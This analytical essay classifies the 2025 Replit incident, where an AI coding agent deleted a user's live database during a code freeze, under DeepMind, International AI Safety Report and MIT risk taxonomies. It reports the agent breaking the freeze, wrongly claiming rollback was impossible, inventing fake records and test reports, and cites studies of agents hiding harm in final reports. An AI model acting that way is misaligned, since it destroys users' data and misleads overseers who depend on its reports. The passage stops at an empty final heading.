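# How the 2025 Replit Database Deletion Is Classified Under Three AI Risk Taxonomies

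## What the three taxonomies are for

In July 2025, an AI agent on the software-building platform Replit deleted a live database even though the database's owner, Jason Lemkin, had declared a freeze on all changes. Lemkin is the founder of the business-software community SaaStr. The agent then wrongly told him that a rollback would not work, and he recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced new safeguards (Fortune, 2025).

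The Replit database deletion could fall under at least four headings across the three taxonomies. Google DeepMind's taxonomy, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), has one heading for mistakes and another for misalignment, which roughly means that a system knowingly does harm its developer did not want. The International AI Safety Report, written for governments, has a heading for reliability challenges, and MIT's AI Risk Repository has one for lack of capability or robustness. The choice of heading matters because the recommended remedies differ. The DeepMind paper recommends ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to prevent mistakes. To guard against misalignment, it recommends that developers treat the AI like an untrusted insider, with access controls and monitoring.

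### The software terms

An agent is an AI system that acts through tools. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question about a database with text, an agent can run the command that deletes the database. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) describes agents as systems that can act, plan and delegate with little or no human oversight. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that this increases the risk because people have fewer chances to step in before a failure does harm.

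A production database is the live one that a running application and its users depend on. Programmers normally try things out on a separate development copy, where a bad command does little harm. Masad wrote that Replit's agent "in development deleted data from the production database", and the company's response included automatically separating the development and production databases.

During a code freeze, nobody may change code or data. Some teams enforce a freeze by removing the permissions needed to make changes. Lemkin's freeze seems to have relied only on instructions. *Incident 1152* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, mentions repeated instructions to make no changes, and Masad responded to complaints about the freeze by promising a planning-only mode that Replit was still building.

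Lemkin was trying out "vibe coding", in which the user describes a goal in ordinary language and the AI implements it. Fortune explains that the user doesn't need to understand syntax or software architecture. A user without that knowledge is badly placed to check what an agent reports about the state of a database.

### Listing risks and coding incidents

A risk taxonomy sorts the ways AI might do harm into defined categories. It is meant to simplify a crowded subject, reveal patterns and gaps, and help people communicate. But Slattery, Saeri and colleagues found in *The AI Risk Repository* (2024) that the many existing classifications conflict, and that two authors who both write "privacy" may mean different things.

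DeepMind's paper calls its third risk area "mistakes", while *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the blog post that announced the paper, calls it "accidents". The post also describes misalignment as the pursuit of a goal different from human intentions, and omits the paper's condition that the system knowingly causes harm. Two coders, one using the paper and the other using the post, could therefore classify the same incident differently even if both read their source correctly.

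Coding, in the social research sense, means assigning an event to categories by applying their written definitions. It differs from listing risks mainly because the author of a hypothetical risk can decide the facts. Shah and colleagues illustrate a "mistake" with an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line, unaware that the line needed maintenance. Because they specify that the agent didn't know, the label follows at once. For a real event, the coder must use social media posts, press reports and a company statement to work out what information the system had.

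A real event can also involve more than one act. Deleting a database and giving false information about its recovery are two acts, so whoever classifies the incident has to decide whether to give them one label or two. Someone writing a list of risks doesn't face this question, because they can split the entries in advance.

In the 2025 version of the MIT repository, lack of capability or robustness accounts for 9% of the entries, and AI pursuing its own goals accounts for 7%. These are shares of the risks that authors have named as possible. They don't measure how often either one happens, so they can't serve as base rates for deciding what a particular agent did.

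Some schemes are made for classifying incidents. The AI Incident Database uses one called Goals, Methods, and Failures, which records the known goal, technology and technical failure of a system. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs a monitor that classifies an event as an incident or only a hazard. Its entry on the Lemkin case is *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025).

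DeepMind's areas, the International AI Safety Report's headings and MIT's categories were not originally made to classify incidents, though MIT's have come closest to being used that way. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* presents a later project that uses a language model to assign the repository's categories to 1,600 reported incidents. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) explains that to make this useful he had to add a severity scale covering ten kinds of harm, including financial loss and property damage. MIT's domains sort types of risk, so they have no separate heading for the most obvious fact about a deleted database, the loss to its owner.

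### Who wrote the schemes, and for whom

DeepMind's April 2025 paper sets out how the company means to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, without causing "severe harm". An incident counts as severe if it is serious enough to significantly harm humanity. Shah and colleagues leave the exact threshold to society, but they say that any harm that happens regularly falls below it. Their example is a self-driving car crash, since human drivers regularly have fatal crashes.

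A lost database falls far below that threshold. For most lesser risks, the paper favours an "observe and mitigate" strategy, in which developers release a technology in stages, look for problems through monitoring, incident reporting and bug bounties, and tighten the safeguards where they find them. The paper is about harms that this strategy would address too late.

This purpose explains the paper's four risk areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks (harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one at fault). Each area groups routes to harm that similar mitigations would block. The paper therefore divides risks by factors such as who, if anyone, has bad intent, and has no category for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Its plan covers only misuse and misalignment. It sets mistakes aside on the expectation that ordinary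 engineering will make severe harm from them much less likely, and structural risks because those need new norms or institutions.

The scheme's labels can still apply to Lemkin's database because the severity bar restricts only the plan. Shah and colleagues state that the four areas apply to harms from AI in general, and their present-day example of a mistake is an AI system that suggested adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick.

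The International AI Safety Report grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where countries agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025, with contributions from 96 experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The second edition, with over 100 experts, came out in February 2026. Both editions summarise evidence for policymakers without recommending policies. They address what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for proof.

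The International AI Safety Report uses its categories to organize a review of the literature, grouping risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The first edition divided malfunctions into reliability issues, bias and loss of control. The second edition concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm from the list. The first edition was finished in December 2024, seven months before the Replit deletion, while the second draws on evidence published up to December 2025, so anyone classifying the deletion should use the second. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, and its examples include the programming agent Claude Code, so an agent like Replit's falls within its scope.

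MIT's repository catalogues risks that other people have named. The project's main page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, offers it as a common frame of reference for researchers, companies, auditors and regulators. Slattery and colleagues, a team led from MIT's FutureTech group, first released the repository in August 2024. They started with 43 documents, and by spring 2025 the repository held 1,612 risks from 65 taxonomies. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) announced nine more frameworks in December 2025. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the paper, counts 1,725 risks from 74 sources.

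The repository sorts every risk twice because the team found that some source documents classified causes and others classified hazards, and the two could not be mapped onto each other. A broad cause such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake" has no fixed place among narrow labels like "Noisy Training Data". The Causal Taxonomy therefore sorts risks by which entity caused them, whether it did so intentionally, and whether this happened before or after deployment. The Domain Taxonomy sorts the same risks by subject into 7 domains and 24 subdomains. The repository covers a far wider range of risks than the other two schemes, including the welfare of AI systems and their carbon footprint. No source document covered more than 19 of the 24 subdomains, and the average was 8.

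### Overlap, severity and inner state

DeepMind's scheme allows one event to carry two labels. Shah and colleagues call their areas "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive" and expect many real cases to be mixtures. They give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which they would address with mitigations for both misalignment and misuse.

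MIT's scheme seems to assign each risk to a single domain, since the shares of its seven domains add up to about 100%. Its Causal Taxonomy has an "Other" option for ambiguous cases, but its Domain Taxonomy does not. Slattery and colleagues did code some risks by domain without choosing a subdomain, and an undecided coder could do the same. The International AI Safety Report's categories are chapter headings, and it has no rule on whether a risk can belong to more than one.

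Severity also works differently in each scheme. The International AI Safety Report uses it to separate two headings within malfunctions. The report reserves loss of control for scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and covers present-day cases of AI behaving in unintended ways in its section on reliability. An agent could therefore flagrantly defy its user and still count as unreliable, as long as someone could stop it afterwards. MIT's categories have no severity threshold, so a trivial error and a disaster can share a subdomain.

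The hardest difference for a coder is whether a classification depends on what goes on inside the system. DeepMind's distinction between misalignment and mistake depends on what the AI knew. Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly, to include information that a model cannot put into words but that a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, could detect. The International AI Safety Report defines reliability as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intended. It defines even deception, as a capability relevant to loss of control, by observable outputs and their effects. A log of database commands is good evidence that an agent did not function as intended, but much weaker evidence of what information the model held when it ran them.

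MIT's question about intent is similar to DeepMind's question about knowledge but relies on different evidence. MIT's taxonomy counts an outcome as intentional if it was the expected result of pursuing a goal. Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its source presented it, "without interpretation", so if the same rule is applied to incidents, the answer depends on which account the coder reads. According to the OECD entry, whose summary is AI-generated, the assistant fabricated data to cover up its error, which supplies a motive. Fortune reports Lemkin's view that the agent, when it gave false information about recovery, had perhaps made up its answer or perhaps did not know that a rollback was available.

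## Establishing what happened before classifying it

Almost all public information about the deletion comes from Jason Lemkin, who posted about his project on X as it went along, with screenshots of the agent's replies, and Amjad Masad, who responded with one statement on 20 July 2025. Most press coverage relies on those posts. As The Stack (2025) pointed out, Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events, so outsiders often can't see what the agent was replying to. Several of the reported figures also come from the agent's own text, which proved wrong on at least one important point.

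### The week before the deletion

Lemkin was new to Replit and at first delighted with it. In a 12 July blog post, he described building a prototype in a few hours. A few days later, he had run up $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan and called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025).

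He also complained that the agent overwrote his code without asking and hid bugs behind fake data and fake reports. It also misreported a unit test, an automatic check that one piece of a program works. Gizmodo's *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* reports that the agent also created a fake algorithm that made the app appear to work.

The best-known fabrication is a database of about 4,000 fictional people, which many accounts treat as part of the deletion. The Economic Times' *AI goes rogue* (2025) describes both in its first sentence. The OECD entry's claim of a cover-up also depends on connecting the two.

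The dates suggest that the agent invented the people in the 4,000 records before the deletion, and so not to hide it. Lemkin described the records in a LinkedIn video about a weekend of work with Replit, in which he also said the agent had finally admitted that it "lied on purpose". He made almost the same remark on the venture capital podcast 20VC, as SaaStr (2025) recounts. 20VC put that episode, *Windsurf x Google x Cognition* (2025), on YouTube on 17 July at 13:59 UTC, just before seven in the morning in California. By Lemkin's own account, the database was still working for most of that day. If the video and the podcast are about the same weekend, as the wording suggests, that weekend was probably 12 and 13 July, several days before the deletion.

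SaaStr's write-up of the podcast complicates this timeline because it lists the deletion of Lemkin's "entire database" among the complaints from that weekend. The write-up is undated, so its author may have added the later deletion afterwards. If not, there was an earlier deletion, which would fit Lemkin's statement on 18 July that the agent had gone rogue "again".

### The freeze

According to Fast Company's exclusive with Masad, quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Lemkin told the agent to "freeze" the code, and when he returned to the project the records were gone.

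He seems to have put the instruction in writing as well. In one screenshot, the agent quotes a directive, "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and a second one requiring it to show all proposed changes first. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* reports that both came from replit.md, a file where users describe how they want the agent to work. Replit's *What's new* (2025) had described this file to users on 11 July, about a week earlier.

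*Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, published by Lemkin's company SaaStr, calls a true code freeze "simply impossible within Replit's architecture". Lemkin tried another freeze on 20 July and wrote that the agent broke it within seconds. In his reply, Masad acknowledged the "pain" over code freezes and did not point to any control that Lemkin had overlooked.

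It is unclear how often Lemkin repeated the freeze instruction. In SaaStr's account, the "eleven separate warnings in ALL CAPS" were about the freeze. In The Register's report, the eleven warnings come from the LinkedIn video about the earlier weekend. Someone classifying the incident can record that Lemkin repeated his instructions, but shouldn't record eleven warnings about this freeze.

### The deletion and its date

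According to LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), the agent wrote that it had run "npm run db:push" without asking. Commands of this kind usually change a database's structure to match definitions in the program's code. If those definitions leave out a table, the change can delete the table and its data. But "db:push" is only the name of a script inside the project, so it doesn't establish what the computer executed.

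The events just before the command are less clear. The agent said that some database queries came back empty, it "panicked", and then it ran the command. If that order is right, something had already gone wrong. The agent may have queried the wrong place, or an earlier step may have emptied the tables. Masad confirmed that the agent deleted data from the production database, but he didn't name a command in the statement as reported.

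The usual figures for the loss, 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, also come from the agent, not from an independent count. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (2025) presents them as part of the agent's admission, where the second number reads "1,196+". SaaStr repeats both figures, including the plus sign, which suggests it copied them from the screenshot. They are probably about right, since Lemkin had the database back and never corrected them in the coverage.

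The term "production database" also needs qualifying. Replit apps at the time used one database for both development and live data, and SaaStr admits that Lemkin's team had not realised this. Thom's post on Replit's blog, *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, also describes an initial set-up with a single shared database. So the agent did not have to get from a test copy into a protected live system. The Stack found "production" a rather grand word for a quickly built pet project, and SaaStr describes an app that the team was still "working to build". Lemkin plainly valued the records, but it is unclear whether anyone else depended on the app at that point.

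Reports disagree about the date by a day. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 18 July, when Lemkin first posted about it. His post that day, headed "Vibe Coding Day 9", says that by the end of "yesterday" he had improved the core pages, "And then -- it deleted our production database." TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* counts 13 July as Day 4, so Day 8, the day he was describing, was 17 July. Masad wrote that Replit had contacted Lemkin on Friday morning, which was 18 July.

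The deletion therefore most likely happened late on 17 July or overnight, California time. Gizmodo's "day 8" is consistent with this, while Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin discovered the loss on Day 9. The Register dates several of the same posts a day later than the other outlets do, which a difference in time zones would explain.

### The false recovery claim and the rollback

Lemkin wanted to restore an earlier version of the database, but the agent told him that rollback did not cover databases and that all versions were gone. His post about this is ambiguous because he wrote "Replit assured me", using the same name for the company and its product. Someone reading quickly could think that the company's support staff had told him this.

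The claim came from the agent, as both SaaStr's account and Fortune report. Masad's explanation, that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", would make no sense if an employee had given the advice. According to SFist (2025), Replit later attributed the claim to "hallucination", the usual term for false output that a model presents as fact. The two explanations are compatible, since a model that lacks the relevant document may well invent an answer.

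Users could have found correct information about rollbacks in Replit's quick-start documentation. The Stack quotes a passage from it stating that a rollback reverses edits "as well as any database changes". The same passage describes this as applying to the "development environment", so a user could have doubted whether a rollback would reach live data. The rollback did reach live data because the development and live environments shared a database.

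Accounts also differ on who recovered the data. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, Fast Company credits Replit, and SFist reports that Replit confirmed a restoration from backup. Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". He probably used Replit's rollback feature, which relied on copies that Replit kept, and each outlet described a different part of the process. LatestLY's copy of his post is dated 18 July, so the false claim can't have delayed the recovery by much more than a day. Nobody seems to have published a count of the restored records.

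Lemkin later told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent "when it told me it deleted the database" and found that it was wrong. He more likely meant the agent's claim that the data were gone for good, since Masad's statement rules out the literal reading that no deletion took place.

### How the outcome changed in later records

The OECD monitor's machine-written entry says that the deletion led to "permanent data loss" and doesn't mention the recovery. The supposed permanent loss is part of the entry's reason for classing the event as an incident. If the error were corrected, that classification could still hold because the entry also cites disruption to the business, but any estimate of severity based on the entry would have to change.

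Other records have the same problem to varying degrees. Hackaday reported that Replit had no rollback features and that "Everything was lost", but also recommended Lemkin's thread about his recovery efforts. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* says the agent deleted the database "without warning or rollback". The AI Incident Database is more careful, noting that the agent was wrong about the rollback and that this delayed recovery, but it still lists "significant data loss" as the result. Gizmodo's headline says the agent wiped a codebase, meaning the program itself, but the agent deleted the data.

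The agent's own false claim is a likely source of the mistake about permanence. Lemkin posted screenshots of the claim and then corrected it, but some writers seem to have repeated the claim without the correction. This matters because people and language models coding hundreds of incidents tend to work from summaries. A coder who read only the OECD entry would record a permanent loss and a cover-up with invented data, while the posts and their dates support a temporary loss and fabrications that probably came earlier.

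### Why "I panicked" is weak evidence

When questioned, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". Many reports treated these statements as a confession, and someone classifying the incident might be tempted to treat them as evidence of its cause.

A language model explains itself the way it writes anything else, by generating text that plausibly follows from the conversation so far. By the time Lemkin asked for reasons, the conversation already showed that the database was empty and that he was angry. His question also supplied much of the answer. Tom's Hardware quotes him asking whether the agent had deleted the database "without permission during a code and action freeze", and the reply repeated the phrase almost word for word. The agent also said it had "panicked", which is what a person might say in that position,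 and models train on plenty of text about such people.

Lemkin also asked the agent to rate the severity of its actions. It gave them 95 out of 100, a score based on no measurement. He had it write an apology email as well, which he said contained lies or half-truths. Torsten Volk, an analyst at Enterprise Strategy Group, told TechTarget that a model "just predicts what 'sounds right'". Volk was describing the technology in general, not this agent, but the rest of the exchange supports his comment.

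The agent's statements in the same conversation were unreliable. Its first reply, as Hackaday quotes it, was that "something happened" to clear the data, with no mention of its own part. It was then wrong about the rollback. It also wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", although Lemkin had been building with Replit for only nine days. The phrase may have referred to contact data SaaStr had collected earlier, but the agent may just as well have produced it because it fits an apology.

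Lemkin's own theory of the model gives another reason for doubt. On a later podcast, which SaaStr wrote up, he said that Claude, the model he was using, will try when asked once, cheat when asked twice, and make things up when asked a third time. His account is anecdotal, but if it is even roughly right, the answers he got by pressing the agent are the least trustworthy, including its earlier admission that it "lied on purpose".

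Some of the agent's text deserves more weight than this. The commands an agent has run usually remain in its conversation, so it could well be right that it ran "db:push". Replit could check that against a log, but it couldn't check the claim about panic that way. The mention of empty queries may be the most useful part of the explanation, because it describes an event that someone could verify.

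The word may still be accurate about what went on inside the model. Testing it would take records of the model's internal activity, or many reruns of the same situation without the empty queries. Neither Lemkin nor Replit appears to have released such records or results.

### What nobody has published

The Stack reports that the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Lemkin's podcast remarks are consistent with this. He blamed Claude by name and complained that Opus 4 cost 7.5 times more to use and "was worse". It is unknown which of the two was running when the agent deleted the database. Replit also wrapped the model in its own instructions and tools, so identifying the model would not show how much of the agent's behaviour came from it.

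Masad promised a post-mortem "to determine exactly what happened" (NDTV, 2025), but Replit does not appear to have published one. Its later blog posts dealt with the product. Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025) describes one about new safety features, and Thom's post explains how Replit moved to separate databases.

The most important gap is that nobody outside Replit can tell whether the freeze instruction was in the agent's context when it ran the command. A model's context is the text it receives each time it produces an output. If the instruction was missing, the agent acted without information that Lemkin thought he had given it; otherwise, it acted against an instruction it had.

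There is some reason to think that an instruction in replit.md would have been in the agent's context. According to Replit's documentation, the agent automatically reads the file and includes its contents in context when it processes a request. But this describes the intended design and doesn't establish what happened in Lemkin's project. Users in a forum thread, *Replit.md fundamental issue*, complained that the agent kept "forgetting" the file, and one of them guessed that a limit on input length was the cause. These few complaints don't outweigh the documentation, but they make it unsafe to assume that the design worked every time. An instruction that Lemkin gave only in the chat would be even less likely to stay in context, because agents in long sessions often drop or condense older messages.

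The agent's later quotation from replit.md shows that the agent had access to the directive when Lemkin confronted it, but the agent could have opened the file for the first time at that moment.

Even if a log showed that the agent had the instruction to change nothing, the agent might have had no sign that "db:push" would empty the tables or that it was working on the live database. The public evidence doesn't establish whether the agent knowingly broke the freeze, or whether it knowingly destroyed data.

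### Fact sheet

The table divides the event into four elements so that a coder can label each separately. "Documented" means that Lemkin and Replit agree on a fact. "One party" means that the fact comes from only one of them. This includes what the agent wrote, which became public through Lemkin's screenshots.

| Element | Fact | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The agent deleted data from the live database | Documented |
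| Deletion | Lemkin had told the agent to freeze the code | Documented; the number of warnings about this freeze is uncertain |
| Deletion | It happened late on 17 July, California time, or overnight | One party (Lemkin); the timing of Replit's Friday message fits |
| Deletion | The loss covered 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies | One party (the agent's text, repeated by SaaStr) |
| Deletion | The command was "npm run db:push", after some empty queries | One party (the agent's text) |
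| Deletion | The freeze instruction was in the agent's context when it acted | Unknown |
| Deletion | The context showed that the command would destroy live data | Unknown |
| Deletion | Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 was running at that moment | Unknown; The Stack names both for the project |
| False recovery claim | The agent, not Replit's staff, ruled out a rollback | Documented |
| False recovery claim | The rollback worked | Documented; no published count of restored records |
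| False recovery claim | The agent lacked the relevant internal documents | One party (Masad) |
| False recovery claim | The model held information that a rollback was possible | Unknown |
| Fabricated data | The agent created about 4,000 fictional people | One party (Lemkin) |
| Fabricated data | It did so before the deletion | One party (Lemkin's remarks, dated by the podcast) |
| Fabricated data | It did so in order to deceive | Unknown; the agent's "admission" is weak evidence |
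| Platform design | Development and live data shared one database | Documented |
| Platform design | Users had no technical means of enforcing a freeze | One party (Lemkin); Masad's reply did not dispute it |

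## Applying Google DeepMind's four risk areas

Under Google DeepMind's scheme, the classification of the Replit deletion depends mostly on what the agent knew, which is where the public evidence is weakest. The definitions still determine a fair amount of the classification if they are applied separately to the deletion, the false recovery claim, the fabricated data and the platform's design.

### Four definitions turned into questions

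Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user intentionally using an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the system itself knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. In a mistake, the system produces an output that causes harm the developer did not intend, without knowing that it would. Structural risks are harms that no human or AI intends and whose causes unfold slowly enough that people could in principle counteract them.

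A harm must meet two further conditions to count as a mistake. The user must not have asked for it or intended it, since that would be misuse. The sequence of outputs must also be short enough that the wider social and technical setting stays roughly constant while the system produces it. Otherwise, the harm is a structural risk.

The paper has no procedure for coding incidents, but its definitions translate into four questions:

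1. Did the user intend the harm? If so, it is misuse.
2. Did the system know that its outputs would cause harm the developer did not intend? If so, it is misalignment.
3. If the system did not know, was the sequence of outputs short? If so, it is a mistake.
4. Would changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls have prevented the harm? If not, it is a structural risk.

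The areas can overlap, so a coder should answer all four questions and not stop at the first match.

Most of the answers are fairly clear for the deletion. Lemkin wanted to keep his data and had told the agent to change nothing, which rules out misuse. By the agent's own account, it ran one command after a few queries, so the sequence was short. A separate production database would have prevented the loss, which rules out a structural risk. Masad said as much when he announced one "to prevent this categorically", in a statement quoted by Tom's Hardware. The remaining question is what the agent knew.

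### What it means for a system to know

Shah and colleagues replace "knowingly" with a more exact test, under which behaviour is misaligned if the system produces harmful outputs for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training, whereas an extrinsic reason lies in the system's surroundings.

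Shah and colleagues' example of an extrinsic reason is a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and nobody has told the AI. The joke counts as a mistake because the harm depends on a fact the system did not have. The same is true of the agent that burns out a power line, because it did not know the line needed maintenance. By contrast, when a model rejects loan applications from minority groups more often, the cause is a part of the model that responds to the applicant's protected status. They count this as misalignment, even though the model needs no hostile goal to behave that way.

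Google DeepMind's glue-on-pizza example fits the test less well. DeepMind calls it a mistake because AI systems can fail to recognise sarcasm and repeat it as serious advice. But nobody withheld information about the situation from the model, and a model trained on a large part of the internet has presumably learned that people don't eat glue. If a probe could find that information inside the model, the advice seems to count as misaligned under the strict test.

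The paper also attributes mistakes to "a lack of capabilities or information", which would cover difficulty recognizing sarcasm. But a lack of capability is as internal to the system as a bias is. The two statements fit together best if "predict" is treated as the key word. On that reading, a system knows its output will do harm, in the relevant sense, if it could work that out and acts anyway, but not if it is too weak to work it out. The Replit agent's classification then depends on whether it had enough information and skill to work out that its command would delete Lemkin's data.

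The AI in the funeral joke example had no way to find out where its user was, but a programming agent can open files and query a database before it acts. Shah and colleagues do not settle whether a fact the agent could have looked up counts as missing information.

### The deletion

The case for misalignment starts with Lemkin's instruction to make no changes, which gave the agent the information it needed to avoid the harm. Obeying that instruction required no understanding of databases and would have saved the data whatever the agent believed about the tables.

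The danger of this type of command is also documented. Prisma, a company that makes database tools, traces most data loss caused by agents to a handful of commands that change a database's structure, and discusses its own "db push" alongside them. Lemkin's project may have used a different tool, but a model trained on programming documentation was probably trained on warnings about such commands, which could be enough for it to "know" the danger in DeepMind's broad sense of the word.

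The agent's report of empty queries supports classifying the deletion as a mistake. In screenshots quoted by heise's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent says it ran the command after seeing a database that appeared to be empty. Analytics India Magazine's *Replit AI Deletes the Company's Entire Database and Lies About it* adds that the agent had assumed the push would be safe. If it thought the database was already empty, it had no reason to expect a push to destroy anything. The agent gave this account after the fact, so it is weak evidence, but it does explain why the agent would run such a command during a freeze.

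An experiment by Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) gives some independent support. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, they rebuilt the incident offline and ran current models through it. They put a code freeze in the system prompt and had a simulated user report that the search for executives was broken. According to a file in the project, testing and production shared one database. The test set-up recreated the executives table in that database, so an agent that ran the tests to check its repair wiped 1,206 production records. The models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database.

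So an agent can cause this loss just by doing its job in the ordinary way. To study what agents noticed across all their rebuilt incidents, not only Replit's, the researchers had another model read the transcripts of 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of these, the agent had already read an output that showed the hazard, but its text never named the hazard before it acted. When a note stated only the bare fact, such as that a database was shared, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still caused harm in 58% of sessions. When the note also spelled out the consequence, harm fell to 1 session in 40. The model seems to have had the fact but failed to infer the consequence, which looks more like a lack of capability than like knowing the action would cause harm.

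Wang and colleagues stopped 208 harmful sessions just before the harmful step and let the same model choose again, changing one thing at a time. In 42 sessions, the model kept doing harm even when shown a clear warning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash accounted for 37 of those sessions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for only 2. A model that goes ahead after being given the missing information is hard to describe as mistaken, so the same act could be misalignment in one model and a mistake in another.

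The experiment is also relevant to the freeze. For rebuilt incidents that included a rule, the researchers chose sessions from replications where the model had usually caused harm and restated the rule in the user's message. The harm rate was still 67% to 80%. Many of the agents apparently did not recognize that the rule covered what they were about to do.

These results apply only partly to the July 2025 incident. Wang and colleagues tested newer models than the ones Replit was using, and their agents destroyed data by running tests, while the Replit agent reported running a database push. A push is more obviously a change than a test run, so the Replit agent was better placed to notice that it was breaking the freeze. Later models can also notice this kind of problem. When the researchers ran GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own programming tools, both asked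 for permission and neither deleted anything in three sessions.

The agent may also have lost the instruction. Wang and colleagues cite an assistant built on the OpenClaw software that condensed its context, dropped the user's instruction to only suggest deletions, and then deleted more than 200 emails. An agent that no longer has the instruction makes a mistake, even on a strict reading of the term, when it violates it.

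If the Replit agent did have the instruction, it probably knew it was making a change without permission but probably did not know it was destroying data. DeepMind's definition concerns harm, and the harm was the lost data. If the push had altered nothing of value, the agent would still have disobeyed Lemkin but would have caused little harm. "Mistake" therefore fits the deletion slightly better than "misalignment".

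### How far "knowingly" stretches

The main objection to that coding comes from a footnote in which Shah and colleagues call their idea of knowledge "very expansive". It includes a model's learned "instinctive" bias and an honest belief, learned in training, that a harmful action is good. If training had left the model with a habit of fixing problems at once when it should stop and ask, its designers would not endorse that habit. A deletion that resulted from it would therefore be misaligned, even if the agent never foresaw the loss.

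There is a little evidence for such a habit. Tom's Hardware reports that by Day 8 of his project, Lemkin was complaining of "rogue changes" and overwritten code, and the push fits the same pattern. But poor memory for instructions, which is a capability problem, could also cause this pattern. Telling the two apart would require testing the model itself.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) raises a similar problem. It puts agents under pressure to reach a target by breaking rules, then asks the same model, in a separate session, to judge what it did. Models that had misbehaved recognised between 61% and 96% of their own bad runs as unethical. GPT-5.5, for instance, recognised 14 of its 17.

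A model thus often has the information needed to condemn its own action, but it is less clear whether it knows the action is wrong when taking it. An agent in the middle of a task lacks the finished record and the direct question about ethics that a judge has. The Replit agent admitted to a "catastrophic error in judgment" after Lemkin had pointed to the problem, which shows only that it could recognize the problem by then.

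The broadest reading of the footnote would leave the mistakes category nearly empty, because almost everything a model does comes from some learned tendency. Even the pizza advice would count as misalignment, but Shah and colleagues use it to illustrate a mistake. They can't have meant the footnote that broadly, so a coder has good reason to apply it only where there is evidence of a specific bias.

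### The false recovery claim

An agent can delete data by mistake and then lie about it, so the Replit agent's statement that a rollback was impossible should be coded separately from the deletion. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, similarly scores how far an agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope on one scale and what it did to avoid detection on another. Of its 44 incidents, 25 involve some of both. None of its listed sources, which are mostly evaluations and AI companies' own reports, cover the Replit deletion.

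DeepMind's paper gives an example of misalignment in which a system gives confident answers that stand up to human scrutiny, while knowing that they are incorrect. The Replit agent's claim that a rollback would not work would match this example only if the agent had information that it would work. Masad said the agent lacked the internal documents. As chief executive, he has some interest in that explanation, but it is consistent with Replit's fixes, which Analytics India Magazine reports include mandatory access to those documents. If he was right, the cause was missing information, much as with the funeral joke.

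Replit's public guide to rollbacks complicates this, because the model may have been trained on it or the agent may have been able to look it up. But the guide covered only the development environment, so a model that had read it could still have wrongly concluded that a rollback would not affect live data.

The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, which made its own failure look worse than it was. This is the best evidence that the claim was sincere, since an agent trying to protect itself would have little reason to say the damage was permanent. Agents that misreport harm usually understate it. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the final message left out or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions by Gemini 3.5 Flash and in 18 of 49 by GPT-5.6-luna.

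The invented answer about rollbacks could still have an intrinsic cause if training rewarded confident answers over admissions of ignorance. Shah and colleagues treat sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, as misalignment for a similar reason: human raters may have rewarded answers that matched their own views. Nobody has shown that training had this effect on the model Replit used, so "mistake" remains the better label for the rollback answer, and it is a more certain label here than for the deletion.

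### The fabricated data

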